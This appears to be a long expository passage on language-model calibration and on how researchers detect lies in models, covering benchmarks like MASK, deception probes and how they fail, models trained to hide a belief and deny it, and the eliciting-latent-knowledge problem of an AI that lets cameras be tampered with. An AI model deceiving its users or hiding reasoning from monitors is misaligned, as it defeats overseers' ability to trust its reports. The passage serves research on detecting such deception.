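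Suppose a model's answers to each of a thousand questions divide in the same way as its answers about *Middlemarch*, and the most common answer names the right person on 600 of the questions.

| What counts as the same answer | Confidence | Share right | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same string | 0.45 | 0.60 | Underconfident |
| The same name | 0.60 | 0.60 | Calibrated |
| The same person | 0.80 | 0.60 | Overconfident |

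The model and its answers are the same in all three rows, but an engineer correcting the model's confidence would raise it, leave it alone or lower it, depending on the row.

### Confidence and marks at the same grain

The table varies the grain of the confidence but always marks an answer right if it names the right person. Nakkiran and colleagues define calibration so that the two can't come apart. They apply one collapsing function $B$, the rule that sorts answers into classes, both to the model's answers and to the reference answer $y$. If $\pi_x(k)$ is the total probability of class $k$ on question $x$, and $k^*$ is the most probable class, then the model is calibrated relative to $B$ if

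$$\Pr\big(B(x,y) = k^* \;\big|\; \pi_x(k^*) = c\big) = c \quad \text{for every level of confidence } c$$

This changes the first row of the table. If $B$ puts each string in its own class, the model's top answer counts as right only if it matches the exact wording of the answer key. If the key uses that wording for 450 of the 600 questions, the share right is 0.45, and the model is calibrated by string as well as by name, though still overconfident by person. At the opposite extreme, a function that puts all answers in one class makes every model perfectly calibrated, because confidence and accuracy are both 1.

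Some published tests measure confidence at one grain and mark answers at another. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced the SimpleQA questions and put each one to OpenAI's models 100 times. They measured confidence by the frequency of the most common string, but had a language model mark the answers by meaning. o1-preview came out roughly calibrated. However, about a third of the reference answers are dates, and "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" count as two answers when confidence is measured but as one when answers are marked. If the model's wording varied much, its confidence by meaning was higher than the reported frequencies, and it was overconfident at that grain. The prompt asked for a best guess, which probably kept the variation small.

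### Calibration and the training penalty

Pretraining teaches a network to predict tokens, not classes of answers, so it is not obvious why the network should be calibrated on those classes. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this calibration with a theorem about the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining.

Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its top class has a probability of 0.7. Someone could multiply the probability of every string in that class by 0.64 and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. The top class's probability would fall to 0.6, and the average penalty on the reference answers would fall by about 0.02. The relative probabilities of different wordings within the class would stay the same.

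The theorem concerns all adjustments of this kind. A rule $\tau$ assigns each level of confidence a number between −1 and 1, and the adjustment multiplies the probability of each string in the top class by $e^{\tau}$ before rescaling. A model is perfectly calibrated relative to $B$ if and only if no such rule lowers its average penalty. To see why, consider applying a tiny fraction of an adjustment. The penalty then changes at the rate

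$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\tau(c_x)\,(c_x - r_x)\,\big]$$

where $c_x$ is the model's confidence on question $x$, and $r_x$ is 1 if the reference answer falls in the top class and 0 if it doesn't. In a calibrated model, $c_x - r_x$ averages zero at every level of confidence, so the rate is zero for every rule. The penalty is also a convex function of the adjustment, so a zero rate means that there is nothing to gain. In a miscalibrated model, a rule that is negative where the model is overconfident and positive where it is underconfident will lower the penalty.

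### What is proved and what is conjectured

The theorem establishes what calibration amounts to, but not that any real model is calibrated. To argue that real models are, Nakkiran and colleagues need two further claims, which they present as conjectures. The first is that a pretrained network has already made any adjustment that would lower the penalty and is easy for it to learn. They cite a proof of a weaker result in support. The second is that these adjustments are easy to learn if the network can tell in advance how its answers will be distributed over the classes. They prove that a small addition to such a network could carry out the adjustment, but this doesn't guarantee that training would find it.

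The network needs this foresight because it writes one token at a time. To make an answer in the top class less likely, it has to change the probability of the first token, and of each later one, according to where that token leads:

$$p'(z) \propto p(z)\,\big[1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g(z)\big]$$

Here $p(z)$ is the original probability of the next token $z$, and $g(z)$ is the probability that an answer continuing with $z$ will end up in the top class. In the example, $e^{\tau}$ is 0.64. "George" nearly always leads to George Eliot, so the network should multiply its probability by 0.64. "Charlotte" never does, so its multiplier is 1. "The" might begin "The author was George Eliot" or "The author was Charlotte Brontë". If it leads to Eliot 70% of the time, its multiplier is 0.75. The network then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. So before writing a word, the network must have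 an estimate of what it is going to answer, but it needs no information about who wrote the book.

The explanation gives no reason to expect calibration when a network works through a hard math problem, because the network usually can't predict its answer before reaching it. It also gives no reason to expect calibration in models trained on rewards, because the theorem depends on the logarithmic penalty.

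### The experiments

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. The models came mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Two datasets contained math problems (GSM8K, grade-school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition level), and two contained factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The researchers prompted the models for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for math only, step-by-step reasoning. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. For math, the classes were usually final answers in a standard notation. A language model sorted the answers to factual questions into classes.

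Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Size made no clear difference, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Pretrained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident in mathematics. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50 answers.

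The researchers also tested foresight directly. They trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how the model's final answers would be distributed. The models whose answers were harder to predict were worse calibrated. This is consistent with the explanation, but most of the hard-to-predict cases involved step-by-step reasoning, which might harm calibration for some other reason.

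The theory behind these results predicts calibration for any collapsing function whose classes the network can easily predict, whether or not the function sorts answers by meaning. A pretrained network should therefore also be calibrated on whether the reference answer has two words, or begins with a vowel. The results are sometimes taken to show that models have confidence in meanings, a reading that the title *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* encourages. But if being calibrated on a way of sorting answers were enough to make that sorting the grain of the model's confidence, the model would have many grains at once.

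The theory also predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it on TruthfulQA, where the answers people write down are often false.

### What later training does to calibration

Researchers usually summarise miscalibration by the *expected calibration error*. They sort answers into $M$ bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

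$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\big|$$

where $n_m$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $m$. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They measured the model's confidence in all four options, right and wrong. These are the averages over the six models, with the tuned versions in their usual chat format.

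| Estimator | ECE, pretrained only | ECE, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Yes-no probability | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Later training raised accuracy but made all three estimators worse. A model would have an error as large as 0.61 if it assigned 86% confidence to every option, because only a quarter of the options are right. Its confidences in four incompatible answers would then add up to 3.44, so they would be incoherent as well as overconfident.

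Part of the problem is a bias towards the model's own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the tuned models the same answer either as their own reply or as a suggestion from the user. On average, the yes-no probability was 0.16 higher and the stated percentage 0.18 higher when the answer was presented as the model's own. The claim being judged, that the answer is right, was the same in both cases.

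Calibration depends on the kind of training that follows pretraining. When Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model, the pretrained version and one fine-tuned to imitate good answers were better calibrated than one that had also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Imitation uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining, while preference learning does not. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a similar effect from rewarding correct solutions in mathematics. The average confidence of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration error grew. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that imitation training can reverse the damage. Qwen models fine-tuned by imitation after reward training had an ECE of 0.034, compared with 0.135 for models given more reward training instead.

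*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) claims that confident errors were 13.7 times as common in the final version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as in its pretrained version. But a count of confident errors doesn't measure calibration, because a model that becomes confident about far more answers can make many more confident errors and still be right as often as its confidence implies.

The evidence is more mixed for sampling confidence. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 long answers to scientific and mathematical questions. They found that, in instruction-tuned and reasoning models, the share of samples agreeing on an answer was well calibrated, while stated and yes-no confidence clustered near the top of the scale and had little relation to accuracy. This conflicts with what Nakkiran and colleagues found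 for step-by-step answers from similar models. Differences in grain may explain some of the conflict. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had models assess each option separately, so the classes were "correct" and "incorrect" instead of the four options. But both teams used GSM8K and sorted its answers by the final number, so grain can't explain all of it. Müller and colleagues also summarise calibration by the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which would be perfect even if accuracy were always 20 points below confidence.

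Two smaller comparisons by Matta and colleagues also go against the general pattern. Further training on human preferences slightly improved the calibration of one Llama model's sampling confidence, and asking another Llama model to think step by step had the same effect. These tests used 200 questions per task, and at least the second model had already been through instruction tuning. Although the preference training improved calibration, it reduced the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.50, so the model's confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

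### Why calibration doesn't reveal a belief

That combination is possible because calibration is a weak requirement. Matta and colleagues point out that an estimator is perfectly calibrated if it always returns the model's overall accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 90% of questions about literature and 30% of an equal number about chemistry. An estimator that returns 0.6 every time has an ECE of exactly 0, yet the number doesn't depend on the question. It would return 0.6 for the claim that Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* and 0.6 for the claim that Brontë did.

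The same example shows that calibration is a property of an estimator on a particular set of questions. The constant estimator is underconfident by 30 points on the literature questions and overconfident by 30 on the chemistry questions. Matta and colleagues make this point with the set of questions that the model gets wrong, on which any confidence above 0 is miscalibrated. That test is harsh because nobody could pick out those questions without knowing the answers. Dividing questions by subject is fairer and leads to the same conclusion.

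The Brier score, here the average squared difference between confidence and the mark (1 or 0), does penalise a constant guess. In the example, both estimators are perfectly calibrated, but the constant one scores 0.24, while the one that returns 0.9 for literature and 0.3 for chemistry scores 0.15. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a Brier score of 0.103 at an accuracy of 76%. A constant guess of 0.76 would have scored 0.182, so the model's confidence carried information about individual answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 at an accuracy of 55%, worse than the 0.247 a constant guess would have scored.

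A good Brier score doesn't show that the confidence a model expresses is its own, because the model may be imitating human writers, a possibility Keeling and Street discuss. It might learn that careful writers sound sure about capital cities and hesitant about the dates of minor battles, and reproduce their percentages. If its accuracy matched these copied percentages, they would be both calibrated and informative.

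The results on pretraining give further reason to distinguish calibration from belief. If Hofweber and colleagues are right that merely pretrained networks have no beliefs about the world, the most reliably calibrated models are the ones for which the case for belief is weakest. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation makes this unsurprising, since it requires a network to predict text and its own answers, and neither obviously requires a belief about novels.

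### The grain of recent calibration claims

Developers now seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration figures in the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They want every benchmark to report calibration alongside accuracy. They accept that nobody has settled what "confidence" and "correct" should refer to for open-ended answers. Researchers who report calibration for such answers have already had to choose what both terms refer to.

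| Study | Confidence measured | What has to match for an answer to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Letter, yes-no, stated | The option on a multiple-choice test |
| Müller and colleagues | Yes-no, stated, sampling | The option, or the final number |
| Matta and colleagues | Yes-no, stated, sampling | The meaning |
| Wei and colleagues | Stated, frequency of a string | The meaning |
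| *Same Answer, Different Confidence* | Stated, token probabilities | The string, wholly or in part |

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of grain. If option A is "George Eliot" and no other option names her, then the letter, the name and the person are either all correct or all incorrect. A model's calibration on such a test therefore doesn't favour any one view of what its confidence attaches to.

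The choice matters when models write their own answers. On SimpleQA, with answers sorted by meaning, Matta and colleagues found calibration errors of 0.78 for stated confidence, 0.70 for the yes-no probability and 0.25 for sampling confidence. They squared the gaps before averaging, so these figures aren't directly comparable with an ECE. Errors as large as 0.78 would remain after most changes to the marking, but smaller differences may not. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* normally marks an answer right if it contains an accepted answer or an accepted answer contains it. By that rule, "Eliot" would match "George Eliot", but so would "George Eliot or Charlotte Brontë". In some settings, switching to exact matches changed whether stated confidence or token probability looked better calibrated.

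The same study shows that the verdict on a model's calibration can change even when the answers and their marks stay the same. Token probabilities depend so much on the prompt that they were underconfident in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset when measured after the question alone, but overconfident in all 20 when measured after the prompt that had produced the answers. A claim that a model is calibrated therefore has to name the estimator and the prompt as well as the grain and the questions.

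Recent frontier models still differ a good deal in stated confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90% to 100% confidence in nearly all its answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in that range when the evidence it needed was easy to find, and slightly overconfident when irrelevant material buried the evidence.

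The largest recent failure concerns a different sort of proposition, that the model itself can solve a given problem. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and state its chance for each. The average was 0.617, but it settled only 10.3% of them. Its Brier score was 0.351, while a constant guess of 0.103 would have scored 0.092. Choosing problems by the model's own estimates probably exaggerated the error, because it favoured problems the model had overrated. Since either a proof or a disproof counted as success, the model could have been 60% sure of settling a conjecture while having no idea whether the conjecture was true.

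## What a lie detector has to know about belief

Calibration compares a model's confidence with the truth, while lying depends on whether a speaker believes what she says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, that to lie is to tell another person something you believe is false, intending them to believe it. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking that he is misleading them. The comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner's statement is true, but he still lied. A model that wrongly says Charlotte Brontë wrote *Middlemarch* isn't lying if it believes she did.

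Researchers who study lying in language models mostly ask whether the model believes what it said, and set aside whether it intended to deceive, because intention is hard to measure. Labeling a statement a lie therefore requires a claim about what the model believes, and the label can depend on how fine-grained that belief is.

### How grain decides whether a model lied

Suppose a model affirms that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* and denies that Mary Ann Evans wrote it. If the two sentences express the same proposition, the model has affirmed and denied the same thing, and an evaluator who takes the affirmation as its belief will call the denial a lie. If they express different propositions, the model may believe one and disbelieve the other, in which case its denial is sincere and it doesn't know that George Eliot was Evans's pen name.

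The table compares this model with one that knows the pen name but has a reason to conceal it. When nothing is at stake, both models say that Eliot wrote the novel, and under pressure both deny that Evans wrote it.

| Model | Answer about Evans when nothing is at stake | Label if belief is read from the answer about Eliot | Label if belief is read from the answer about Evans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never connected the names | She didn't write it | Lie | Honest mistake |
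| Knows the pen name | She wrote it | Lie | Lie |

An evaluator who infers each model's belief from its answer about Evans labels both cases correctly. But if nobody had asked about Evans beforehand, an evaluator who accepted only that exact sentence as evidence would have no evidence, even if the second model had explained elsewhere that Evans and Eliot were the same person.

A defender of coarse propositions can avoid accusing the first model of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a common account of stating something, from Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan. On this account, a speaker states a proposition only if she believes her words have a standard use that expresses it. A model that doesn't know whom "Mary Ann Evans" names has no such belief about its sentence, so it hasn't stated the opposite of what it believes. This seems correct, but it means the evaluator has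 to find out what the model believes about names as well as novels.

The traditional definition also treats belief as all or nothing, but some philosophers think a statement is a lie if the speaker believes it is probably false. Suppose we apply this standard to the 100 *Middlemarch* answers and treat frequencies as credences. If we sort the answers by person, the 20 answers naming Brontë are lies, because the model's credence in each is only 0.20. If we sort them by name, the 20 Evans answers are lies too. If we sort them by string, even "George Eliot" has a credence of only 0.45, so the model lied 100 times. It is absurd to say that the model lied because a program drew tokens at random. This is another reason not to equate frequencies with credences, unless a sampled answer is closer to a guess than to an unqualified assertion.

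### Misleading truths

A speaker can also deceive without saying anything she believes to be false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. On the traditional definition she hasn't lied, though some philosophers would count any statement made with an intention to deceive as a lie.

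Making propositions coarser doesn't turn Mary's answer into a lie. Her words suggest that she hasn't seen Valentino but don't entail it, since in some possible worlds he is ill and she sees him anyway. To call the answer a lie, we would need a theory of what statements suggest in conversation, and no rule for when two propositions are the same provides one. There is also a problem with counting everything a statement entails as part of what is stated. A model that thinks George Eliot was a man, and sincerely says that Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*, would then have stated that a woman wrote it. The model believes this is false, but it clearly hasn't lied.

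A detector that only compares statements with beliefs will miss a model that deceives by choosing which truths to tell. Other kinds of deception may require other tools. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes for kinds such as partial truth, evasion and concealment. Over ten datasets, a general probe had an average AUROC of 0.69, and the best specialised probe for each dataset averaged 0.80. They picked the best probes after seeing the results, so 0.80 is an upper limit.

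### How studies establish what a model believes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 scenarios that give a model a reason to say something false. Each concerns a proposition with a blank, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 ___ above 5%," where the blank is "was" or "was not." The researchers put the model under pressure in one conversation and ask about the same proposition neutrally in others. A language model identifies how each reply fills the blank, and a program counts the reply under pressure as a lie if its answer differs from the neutral one.

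They ask the neutral question three times. For yes-no propositions, they add two questions about related details. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief and don't count a lie. They also don't count evasions as lies, and they leave out lies of omission.

Converting replies into values means sorting them into paraphrase classes relative to a question. The related questions also require the belief to carry over to at least a few of its consequences. This requirement keeps a model that never connected Eliot with Evans from being recorded as lying. Suppose that the model denies a proposition about Evans, and that one related question is who wrote *Middlemarch*. A judge that knows the pen name would find the answer "George Eliot" inconsistent with the denial and record no belief, while a judge that doesn't know it would find the answers consistent and the denial sincere.

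However, the consistency rule discards many uncertain beliefs. If a model says "yes" 80% of the time, independently each time, the probability that its three answers agree is only 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52. The rule would discard almost half of such cases before the related questions had any effect. The test therefore mostly measures lies about things the model is nearly certain of.

The discarded cases also affect the scores, because Ren and colleagues define honesty as the share of all cases in which the model doesn't lie. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1% of cases and was honest in 13.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% and was honest in 47.6%. The small model gets the better honesty score, 86.9% against 73.4%, mostly because it evaded or had no consistent belief. If we count only the cases where each model either lied or was honest, the small one lied 49% of the time and Sonnet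 36%. Both models are long out of date, but the choice of denominator affects any comparison between models that differ in knowledge. When the researchers excluded cases without a belief, larger models still tended to score as less honest, but the tendency was weaker.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, use a simpler standard. A model's *default belief* is the answer it gives consistently across five samples as an ordinary helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They then have the model play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Any answer that contradicts the default belief counts as a lie, even if it suits the character. They reason that the user sees the same falsehood whatever the cause. By the traditional definition, an actor speaking her lines isn't lying, because she doesn't intend the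 audience to believe them.

The assistant and the character answer the same yes-no question in the same words, so the comparison doesn't require deciding whether two wordings express the same proposition, or whether believing a proposition means believing its consequences. The results are therefore compatible with any of the views about how finely to distinguish propositions.

But von Klinski and colleagues also drop every question that the assistant answers wrongly. In the remaining cases the believed answer is always true, so a detector that responded only to truth would look like a perfect lie detector. The two kinds of detector would give different results in cases like that of Sartre's prisoner. If a model wrongly believes that Evans did not write *Middlemarch* and says under pressure that she did, it has lied, but a detector of falsehood would miss the lie because the statement is true.

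### Whether the belief survives the pressure

These methods find a belief in one conversation and assume that the model still has it in another. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt this assumption in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this without strong evidence that it couldn't be Qwen. They conclude that the instruction had changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, a method that compared Gemini's claim with its usual answer would label a sincere mistake as a lie.

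When Gemini played characters from Ren and colleagues' scenarios, it almost always went back to being Gemini once told that it could stop role-playing. In one scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent questioned by the president and described its own posture and steady voice between lines of dialogue. Smith and colleagues take these descriptions as a sign that it was writing fiction. Gemini's own belief had probably survived the role-play, but it may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

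They also question whether a belief has an exact content. Suppose a man arrives at work without his keycard and says he left it at home. We could describe him as believing that it is in the bedroom, that it is on a flat surface, or that it is in a coat pocket, and there may be no fact about which he believes. If he then says "It's in the bedroom", there may be no fact about whether he is lying. But "It's in my hand" contradicts every reasonable description of his belief, so it is a lie under all of them.

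An evaluator could adopt a rule of labelling a statement a lie only if it contradicts the model's belief under every reasonable description. A model that reliably names Eliot as the author and then insists that Brontë is would still count as lying. The denial about Evans would count only if there were evidence that the model had connected Evans with Eliot. The rule would make labels more reliable but would leave many statements unlabelled.

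### Lies by models with verified beliefs

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the most careful attempt to verify beliefs. It requires that a model know it is lying in the same conversation where it lies, whereas some earlier work required only that the model hold the contrary belief in some conversation. The paper surveys seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie and finds limited evidence that most of them held the relevant beliefs. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might say it by reflex.

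They first instructed 31 open models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia, and tested four detectors on them. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Lies were easier to detect in more capable models, with rank correlations between capability and detection of 0.41 to 0.71 across the detectors.

They then trained 13 models with hidden behaviours. One learned to treat every user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine forms for the speaker, citing the user's gender in its written reasoning. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny it, then said it had no information.

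This reasoning matters because the French alone doesn't show what the model believes. The model might believe that the user is a woman, or just that feminine endings are called for, and only the first belief makes the denial a lie. Since training had included written reasoning, Cooney and colleagues also checked whether the belief affected tasks unlike those in training. The two base models they trained to regard the user as male or female relied on the assigned gender in 60% and 78% of such tasks. Even a model with a firm belief might not rely on gender in every task, because gender was relevant to the tasks but not strictly required.

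The table gives median results for the three detectors that use activations or token probabilities. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the detector reads | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
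| Activations during the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Two of the detectors still had an AUROC of 0.75, so part of their fall in balanced accuracy comes from the cut-off between "lie" and "honest", which the researchers had set using ordinary conversations. The first and third detectors in the table also did badly when the researchers instructed a model with no special training to hide the user's gender, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" detector still scored 0.85 in that test, which suggests that the training caused its decline.

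A language model that read the written reasoning did much better on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had discarded answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, so a model that read the reasoning could be expected to catch the lies that remained.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is general. To label a statement a lie, someone has to show that the model believes the opposite, which is already a form of lie detection. Any test set can therefore contain only lies that some method could expose. Doctors have a similar problem when they check a blood test against a biopsy. The comparison is useful because the biopsy relies on different evidence, but it can't show how the blood test performs on cases that the biopsy misses. In the same way, we can learn little from these results about a model that never mentions in its reasoning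 what it is hiding.

Mistaken labels would also make a good detector look worse. If a fifth of the supposed lies were sincere, a perfect detector would catch only 80% of them and score 0.90. Mislabeling could explain scores near 0.5 only if most of the labels were wrong. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports much better detection in the same setting, so the low scores probably came more from weak earlier detectors than from any absence of belief.

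### What the detectors respond to

A detector can also score well without responding to belief. When von Klinski and colleagues tested existing probes on Llama 3.3 70B, most had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer had come from the default assistant and every false one from a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the character's instructions. The researchers removed this clue by placing both answers after the same instructions. The "did you lie?" probe then fell from 0.90 to 0.33, so it usually rated the true answer as the lie.

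Another test separated truth from obedience. In one problem, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The two replies were "(13)" and "[11]", so only the first was correct and only the second followed the format. On such problems, all but one of the existing probes tended to rate the obedient wrong answer as more truthful, and the exception did badly elsewhere. A new probe, trained partly on true answers that broke an instruction, passed this test and scored 0.98 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

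Another possible explanation is that the "did you lie?" probe responds to the character's belief. A flat-earther who says that the Earth is round is lying by that standard. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe passed all the tests for misleading features, including one with a character who privately held a false belief, yet it scored only 0.17 when the answers followed a character's instructions. Passing the private-belief test counts against this explanation, but the character in that test was not asked to voice the belief. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that other misleading features remain to be found.

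### Whether models connect assertion with belief

Lying works because a person who asserts something presents herself as believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models 200 sentences of this form, attributed each to a speaker called Robin, and asked whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted them more often than outright contradictions but less often than ordinary sentences, as people do.

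This judgment mostly held when the sentence was reworded. The researchers paraphrased the second half of the sentence in three ways and inserted other material between the halves in two ways. No family of models accepted the reworded sentences more often than the originals, but some individual models did. Gemma 31B and Claude Haiku 5.5, when answering without written reasoning, more often accepted "but I don't think it is", perhaps because it can mean "I think it isn't". K2 32B, when it reasoned first, accepted all three paraphrases more often.

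The models also responded to what Robin was doing. If she was reading the first half from a worksheet and adding her own comment, the sentence makes sense, because reading aloud doesn't commit her to what she reads. This change raised acceptance by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without, compared with 6 and 15 for ordinary sentences.

Even so, the models don't seem to reach these judgments by thinking about Robin's beliefs. Zheng and colleagues asked them what she would say in each of 12 situations and, separately, which situations she might be in if she uttered the odd sentence. On the first question, most models had her assert only what she believed. But on the second, they often chose situations in which, according to their answers to the first, she wouldn't have said it. Models that reasoned before answering were less consistent across the two questions. In the Qwen family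 and Haiku, more than 89% of the written reasoning mentioned Moore by name, so the models were apparently recalling a rule about a famous type of sentence.

A model can apply such a rule whatever it thinks about the weather, so its stable judgments are not evidence of a stable credence in the claim. They also don't show that the model's own assertions express its beliefs. Detectors that ask a model about its last answer depend on the model having a similar grasp of what lying is. When Cooney and colleagues replaced "did you lie?" with a question about whether the model had been honest, or whether its answer was truthful, median balanced accuracy on instructed lies changed only from 0.82 to 0.79. But they had kept only questions on which the model's belief was correct, so the lies they tested were also false. Sartre's prisoner could admit that he had lied and still call his answer truthful,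 if he took "truthful" to mean "true".

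## Truth probes and eliciting latent knowledge

Asking a model whether it has just lied works only if the model can identify a lie and will report it. Researchers could avoid both conditions by reading the model's beliefs from its internal states. They would then have to decide which state represents the answer to a given question, and that depends on what proposition the question is about.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

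*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that operates the machinery of a vault holding a diamond. The AI predicts what a security camera would show under each plan, and it chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. The AI's computation must reflect the tampering somewhere, or it could not have predicted the false picture. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the AI to report such facts. The obvious method is to train an extra output, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

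People can supply reliable answers only for plans they can follow, and two different reporters would fit those answers equally well. A *direct translator* answers from the model's own picture of events. A *human simulator* gives the answer a person watching the video would give. The two disagree only when the person would be wrong. Suppose a model has learned that George Eliot was a woman, but the person grading its answers assumes from the name that Eliot was a man. Asked whether a woman wrote *Middlemarch*, the direct translator says yes and the human simulator says no. The grader will mark the direct translator wrong, so grading mistakes push training towards the human simulator.

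"The diamond is in the vault" and "A person watching the video would think the diamond is in the vault" have the same truth value in every training example. A finer theory of propositions would not solve this problem. The two sentences are true in different possible worlds, so even the coarsest view already counts them as two propositions.

Christiano and colleagues therefore look for other ways to favour the direct translator, such as penalising complicated reporters. A human simulator has to model human reasoning, while a direct translator only has to find the diamond. But as the AI's model of the world becomes larger and less like ours, the direct translator grows more complicated and the human simulator doesn't. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which compares two worlds with identical videos, one where the diamond is safe and one where it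 has been stolen. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter could earn that reward by tracking any difference between the two worlds, such as whether someone opened a door.

### Matching a question to an internal state

A direct translator needs a rule that turns the model's states into answers. Suppose the model tracks the diamond by its coordinates and gives a probability of 0.6 to positions on the pedestal, 0.3 to positions elsewhere in the vault and 0.1 to positions outside. If the question is whether the diamond is in the vault, the translator adds the first two and reports 0.9. This sum is a collapsing function applied to positions instead of strings, and its result depends on grain in the same way, since the translator would report 0.6 if the question were whether the diamond is on the pedestal.

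This sum is possible only because the model represents the diamond's position. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the worst case Christiano and colleagues consider, the AI predicts videos very well without representing anything that corresponds to a diamond or a robber.

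Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that represents the world as constantly changing physical fields. Someone asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" Nothing in the AI's description has to stay the same from one minute to the next. They think it should still say yes if the chair has stood there the whole time, but not if someone has swapped it for a lookalike. The right answer depends on why the chair looks the same, so the translator has to recognise a class of histories rather than a single state that means "same chair".

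Some questions fit the AI's states even less well. Suppose people think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while an AI represents viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present if the guests caught flu, but not if someone poisoned them. The first answer is strictly false, because miasma doesn't exist. They would not fault a method for failing on this question, because they ask only for answers that would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. That restriction is sensible if the aim is to detect theft, but it means a method could meet their standard without giving a definite credence to claims whose terms fit the model's states poorly.

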